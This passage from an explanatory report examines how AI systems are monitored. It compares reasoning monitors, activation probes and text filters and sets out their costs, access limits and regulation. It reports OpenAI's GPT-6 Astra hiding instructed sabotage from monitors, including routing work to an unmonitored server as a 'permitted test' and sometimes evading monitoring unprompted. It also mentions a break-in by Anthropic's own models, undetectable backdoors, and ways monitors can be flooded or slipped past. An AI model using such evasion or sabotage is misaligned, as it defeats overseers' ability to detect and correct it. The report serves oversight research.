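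That question could be answered from memory. OpenAI has found no sign that when Astra needs to reason, it can hide that reasoning in unrelated text, and concludes that the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that takes little thought. This is somewhat reassuring, but a more capable model can do more without writing anything down.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems while doing a normal programming job, and to hide the sabotage from monitors. Astra was considerably better than Sol at evading a monitor that read only the model's reasoning. Monitors that could see the model's actions caught far more. A sensitive monitor that read both reasoning and actions missed almost nothing, although in one case Astra passed off a switch to an unmonitored server as a permitted test. OpenAI's regular monitoring system sometimes did not rate the sabotage urgent enough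 to page the security team.

A model's reasoning reveals more than its actions do, unless the model is trying to hide something. In that case its actions are harder to disguise, because it can't carry out sabotage without acting. An operator that had stopped reading tool calls in order to read the reasoning would have done badly in the sabotage test.

They also weaken the lesson of the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. According to OpenAI, Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI also says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often overall than Sol. But the system card also describes some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring simply because it knew about the monitoring,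 which OpenAI did not see in Sol.

Changes in model design could further reduce the value of this signal. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its work before it writes anything. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less alarmed by Astra itself than by the chance that its example would lead other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard. If reasoning moves out of the text, monitors will depend more on activations. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

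### Evasion and undetectable backdoors

Models can be trained or prompted to evade both monitors that read text and monitors that read activations. A monitor's high detection rate on models that aren't hiding anything is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a model that is.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues raised a more fundamental objection in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. They proved that, for certain simple networks, whoever does the training can plant a backdoor that nobody else can detect in a realistic amount of time, even with all the weights and training data. In these networks, the first layer consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes after it. A dishonest trainer chooses numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. The proof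 assumes that a mathematical problem used in cryptography is as hard as experts believe.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that full access to a model will always be enough to certify it, but it doesn't show that inspection is pointless. The proof doesn't extend to today's language models. Another construction in the same paper works for any network but hides the backdoor only from people who can do no more than send queries, so inspection may still find backdoors that outside testing cannot. The theorem is also about examining a model without knowing the trigger. It doesn't prove that a monitor on live traffic must fail, because the monitor might record the trigger as it arrives and the model's response to it.

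The insurer's payment limit, by contrast, would hold even if the model had such a backdoor.

### When two imperfect monitors are better than one

Supporters of internal monitoring can grant that probes miss a good deal and that reasoning can mislead, but reply that a second monitor can help even if it is no better than the first, as long as it makes different mistakes.

Suppose a text filter misses 5 per cent of harmful cases and a probe misses 20 per cent, and the operator acts if either raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 per cent. The weaker monitor has cut the misses to a fifth. If some cases are hard for both, the errors are correlated, and the share that gets past both is:

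*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *p* and *q* are the two miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses.

| Correlation between the misses | Harmful cases that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% |
| 0.46 | 5.0% |

A correlation of 0.3 removes about two-thirds of the benefit. At 0.46, the highest correlation these miss rates allow, the probe misses everything the filter misses and adds nothing. The correlation therefore matters as much as the probe's accuracy, but developers rarely publish it. Cunningham and colleagues show that the probe and the filter differ by comparing how the classifiers rank the attacks, but a correlation between rankings can't be used in this formula.

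In the Gemini results, the text classifier missed 20.7 per cent of the requests rewritten as stories, and the probe missed 42.5 per cent. Together they would miss about 8.8 per cent if their errors were independent and 20.7 per cent in the worst case. Attackers would push the figure towards the worst case, because they keep looking for requests that get past both monitors. A correlation measured on a fixed set of old attacks will therefore tend to make the pair look better than it is.

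False alarms also add up. If the filter and the probe each wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, and they flag different ones, together they flag about 0.2 per cent. For a chatbot with 10 million requests, that is about 20,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The operator could act only when both monitors agree, which would almost eliminate false alarms if their errors were independent. But a harmful request would then get through whenever either monitor missed it, raising the overall miss rate to 24 per cent, much higher than with the filter alone.

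Anthropic's arrangement falls between these two rules. The probe can flag 5.5 per cent of the traffic because flagging a conversation doesn't refuse it. Flagged conversations go to the text filter, and the system uses the combined score to decide whether to refuse. The text filter never runs on conversations the probe doesn't flag, so an attack the probe misses gets through even if the filter would have caught it. The system also refused slightly more real traffic than the two text filters in sequence, 0.050 per cent compared with 0.036 per cent, although Anthropic measured the two on different models and at different times.

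## What internal monitoring costs and who is able to do it

Anthropic and Google can pair a probe with a text filter because they run the models they want to monitor. The insurer rents its model from another company and never receives the activations, so it couldn't monitor the model's internals even if it accepted the critics' whole case. Other operators could do so but find it slow or expensive, and some have promised their customers that they won't.

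### Who can see what

The insurer uses its model through an API (application programming interface): its software sends prompts to the supplier's machines and receives replies. The insurer could instead use its own machines to run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights.

| What there is to watch | Developer running its own model | Customer using a closed model through an API | User running open weights |
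|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Yes | Its own | Yes |
| The agents' memory, files and messages | For customers' agents, only what reaches the model | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning text | In full | Usually a summary | In full |
| Activations | Yes | No | Yes |

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses evidence from four vendors to rate twenty ways of governing models in use. None of the vendors offers monitoring of a model's internals through its API.

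The APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally return a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the raw text, a practice all three had adopted by mid-2025. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding the raw text: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The second reason is also a good argument for having someone read the raw text. A customer can run a monitor on the summary, but the summary may omit what the monitor needed to flag.

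The same paper proposes giving access to qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the company. They would also see enough of a model's design to check whether it still has to reason in text, which is uncertain now that GPT-6 Astra passes activations through the same layers repeatedly. An insurer would not qualify and could at best read what the evaluators publish.

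The developer can't see everything either. In the insurer's March claim, the supplier's machines receive the assistant's note as part of the prompt, with nothing to show where it came from. The insurer keeps the memory and could trace the note back to January, but it can't examine the model's activations from when the model read the hidden line.

A user of open weights can monitor both the model's interfaces and its internals, but needs the hardware and engineers to do so and is limited to the models that developers publish. Open weights are less helpful to anyone else who wants to monitor that user. Ansari finds that further training can remove controls built into a model, and that none of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

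### Two exabytes for a trillion tokens

Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte values for every token. That is 2 MB per token, compared with about four bytes for the token's English text. These numbers are realistic for a large model. Figures in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) give Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, 663,552 values per token, which would take up 1.3 MB.

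The table compares a large provider with an insurer that handles 10,000 claims a year at 20,000 tokens each.

| What the operator stores | Per token | Insurer, 200 million tokens | Provider, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 bytes | 800 MB | 4 terabytes |
| Activations of one layer | 20 kB | 4 terabytes | 20 petabytes |
| Activations of all layers | 2 MB | 400 terabytes | 2 exabytes |

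Storing two exabytes of activations would take two million one-terabyte disks, so a large provider has to score activations as the model produces them and then discard them. A probe on one layer reads 20 kB per token. If it records a two-byte score for each token, a trillion tokens produce 2 terabytes of scores.

Storing activations is practical for smaller collections. Kramár and colleagues recommend keeping them on disk when training a probe on a single layer, because engineers can then try new designs quickly. Anthropic's probe uses every layer, so its researchers preferred to regenerate the activations during training. Long prompts are a problem even with one layer. At 20 kB per token, a million-token prompt produces 20 GB of activations, and training on such prompts cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much as training on short ones.

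An operator that discards activations can get almost the same ones later by running the text through the model again, if it has kept the text and the exact version of the model. Investigators could do this for a few suspicious conversations.

### Getting activations off the chip

Researchers who study activations often copy them off the accelerator chip, which can be slow. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) collected about 3 terabytes of data, mostly activations, from models on local machines. Saving the activations slowed the models substantially, and the work took weeks to months.

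Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, attribute much of the delay to the tools. Common tools make the model wait during each copy. Their system, DMI-Lib, puts the copy in a separate buffer on the accelerator and moves it out while the model continues. With seven observation points in every layer, DMI-Lib slowed batch processing by 0.4 to 6.8 per cent, compared with 34 to 60 per cent for the standard method in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. When requests arrived one by one, as in a live service, DMI-Lib added about 6 per cent on average at moderate load. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the biggest models.

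Better software can't increase the bandwidth between the accelerator and the rest of the machine. At 2 MB per token, a link that carries 50 GB per second is full at 25,000 tokens per second. Yu and colleagues deliberately overloaded their link by having a model read prompts with all 325 observation points switched on, and the work took roughly seven to eight times as long.

When the system is overloaded, DMI-Lib lets the operator choose whether the model waits or the system stops observing some requests, for example the newest ones. Skipping a few requests is harmless for research, but an attacker could flood the service so that a harmful request goes unrecorded.

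A probe that runs on the accelerator avoids most of this traffic, since only its score has to leave the chip. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, reading the activations and applying a probe once per request took 0.35 to 0.69 milliseconds on six open models. The paper describes this as less than 1 per cent overhead, which is fair for a reply of ordinary length. But it also gives 5 to 50 milliseconds as the time to generate one token, so the same delay after every token could add as much as 14 per cent to generation time. Code written for continuous use would presumably be faster.

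### Probes against separate classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the arithmetic needed to monitor a model with 46 layers of 4,096 values. A probe that reads every value needs one multiplication and one addition for each, or about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many. A guarded model with 27 billion parameters performs about 54 billion operations per token, so the classifier adds about 15 per cent to the work and the probe adds less than a thousandth of 1 per cent.

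Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models they compared them with. They warn that checking everything with a second model as capable as the first could double an operator's bill. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on every prompt cost about fifty times as much as using it only where the probe was uncertain.

Cunningham and colleagues give the compute that each of Anthropic's four complete systems uses, relative to the oldest one. The last column is a rough estimate. It assumes that the oldest system added 23.7 per cent to the compute, the figure Anthropic reported for its earlier filters.

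| System | Uses activations | Cost relative to the oldest | Rough addition to the cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | No | 100% | 24% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | No | 150% | 36% |
| Two such filters in sequence | No | 27.8% | 7% |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | Yes | 3.5% | 0.8% |

The step from 150 to 27.8 per cent did not require access to activations. It came from newer classifier models, better engineering, and a lightweight first filter that kept most traffic from reaching the heavier one. The probe then replaced that first filter, which had accounted for about 77 per cent of the remaining overhead. A customer with access only to text could in principle run the third system but not the fourth, because the probe needs activations.

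The black-box approach saves compute, as intended, for the payment limit, which takes almost none to run. For checks on meaning, it doesn't save compute if the operator has the model's activations, because an internal monitor then takes far less to run than a filter made from another language model.

Running costs don't include the work of building a probe. Someone has to collect and label examples, choose thresholds and hire people to attack the probe. Attacking Anthropic's final system alone took more than 1,700 hours. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points. All of this work may need repeating when the model changes. A provider can spread the expense over billions of conversations, but the insurer has only 10,000 claims.

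*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to make probes reusable. It describes activations by comparing them with a fixed set of reference examples, so that a monitor trained on one open model can transfer to another. An operator would still need access to the new model's activations and would have to run the model on the reference examples, the step that used the most compute in the experiments.

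### Traffic inside a computing cluster

Zero trust calls for inspecting internal traffic, and an AI cluster has a lot of it. Accelerators that share a large model constantly exchange results and often have to wait for one another, so a delay on one link can leave many expensive chips idle. NIST's guide to the security of high-performance computers, SP 800-223 (2024), lists performance requirements among the reasons these systems are hard to secure.

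Encrypting the links has a similar overhead. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it takes 3 per cent of an accelerator's computing power, which is equivalent to 300 accelerators in a cluster of 10,000.

In SecurityWeek's *Enhancing Data Center Security Without Sacrificing Performance*, Nadir Izrael claims that some operators quietly disable security software on their most critical machines and hope that the perimeter holds. He works for Armis, a security vendor, and offers no evidence, but operators do have an incentive to do this.

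Izrael's remedy is to give each server a data processing unit, a separate processor that sits between the server and the network. It inspects traffic without taking time from the main processors, and it keeps working even if an intruder takes over the server's operating system. Izrael says this does not reduce performance, but gives no measurements.

A processor in that position doesn't monitor data that accelerators in the same server exchange over their own links. According to Izrael, it also reads system information but not application content, which protects privacy but limits what its data can explain. During OpenAI's tests, it might have shown that hundreds of sandboxes were using one package service heavily, but it would not have shown what the agents were writing to one another.

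### Monitoring and privacy

Every form of internal monitoring so far assumes that the operator is allowed to inspect the system's internals. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring a training run, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology.

Some providers promise business customers that they will not keep prompts and replies. A provider can still use a probe under that promise, since the probe can score a conversation and save only the score. Investigations are harder, because without the text nobody can recompute the activations or connect the insurer's January invoice with its March payment. Anthropic found the April break-in by its own models only because it still had the transcripts in July.

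Confidential computing uses hardware instead of a promise to protect customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how a protected area of a chip can hide its memory even from the machine's operating system. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running there, so customers can check that the program doesn't save or copy their data. To keep the area private, the hardware switches off the usual debugging and tracing tools, so nobody can monitor the program from outside.

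Developers can use the same hardware to hide a model from its customers, so a company might run a closed model on its own servers and still be unable to see the weights or activations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for its two highest levels of weight security. Protecting a dangerous model from theft in this way therefore also blocks any internal monitor that the developer did not build in.

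In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Gloria Z (2026) proposes building the monitor into the program that runs in the protected area. The program would pass every request through safety classifiers, keep a tamper-evident log of how it handled each one, and send suspicious cases to a second protected system for a decision. An inspector would examine the program and check the attestation without reading anybody's conversations. A probe could in principle also run in the protected area. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have already published designs for private AI services of this type, so some of the necessary technology exists for commercial reasons.

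The proposal moves trust from the operator to the hardware and its makers. Anyone who controls a chip maker's signing keys could forge an attestation. An attestation may also omit settings that change what the program does, a problem the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised in its audit of WhatsApp's design. Measurements that would help an inspector, such as counts of the operations a chip performs, can also leak the secrets the hardware is meant to protect.

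An accurate attestation also covers only one program, and the same machine could run a second one with no monitor. Gloria Z calculates that an operator with 10,000 accelerators who diverted 1 per cent of their capacity could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 100 days, enough to reach a limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. A secret second program is a serious concern between rival states but less of one for the insurer, which mainly wants assurance that its supplier runs the filters it advertises and doesn't keep claimants' letters.

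### What the European standard requires

Cost and access also shape the rules. The standards organisation ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) as a European standard in December 2025. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Provision | Who | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Log system and user actions, to support compliance, investigations and repairs | Operators | Shall |
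| Analyse the logs for anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour | Operators | Should |
| Monitor internal states where this could help to address security threats or enable future analysis | Operators and developers | Should |
| Monitor performance over time for changes that could affect security | Operators and developers | Should |

One provision of the ETSI standard covers "internal states", but it is only a recommendation, and the standard doesn't define the term. It could include activations, but an operator could also read it as the memory and settings of the surrounding software. ETSI also tells operators to consider the cost of implementation when they choose controls. The insurer could therefore comply without seeing any activations. This is sensible, because requiring access to them would rule out most rented models.

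The standard is harder to defend where it requires an operator to record what its system does but only recommends that anyone read the record. Anthropic's unread transcripts from April would have satisfied the logging requirement.

Many companies may not have got even that far. Raconteur, in promotional content for the security vendor Netskope, cites a Netskope survey of 1,253 cybersecurity professionals. Of those surveyed, 32 per cent said they had no visibility into what their AI agents do, 35 per cent said they found out only from logs afterwards, and 9 per cent said they could stop a harmful action before it was complete. Netskope sells products for this problem, so the figures probably don't understate it. But much of the monitoring these companies lack requires no access to a model's internals. The insurer runs the payment tool and memory on its own software, so it can record every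 call and every note without asking its supplier.
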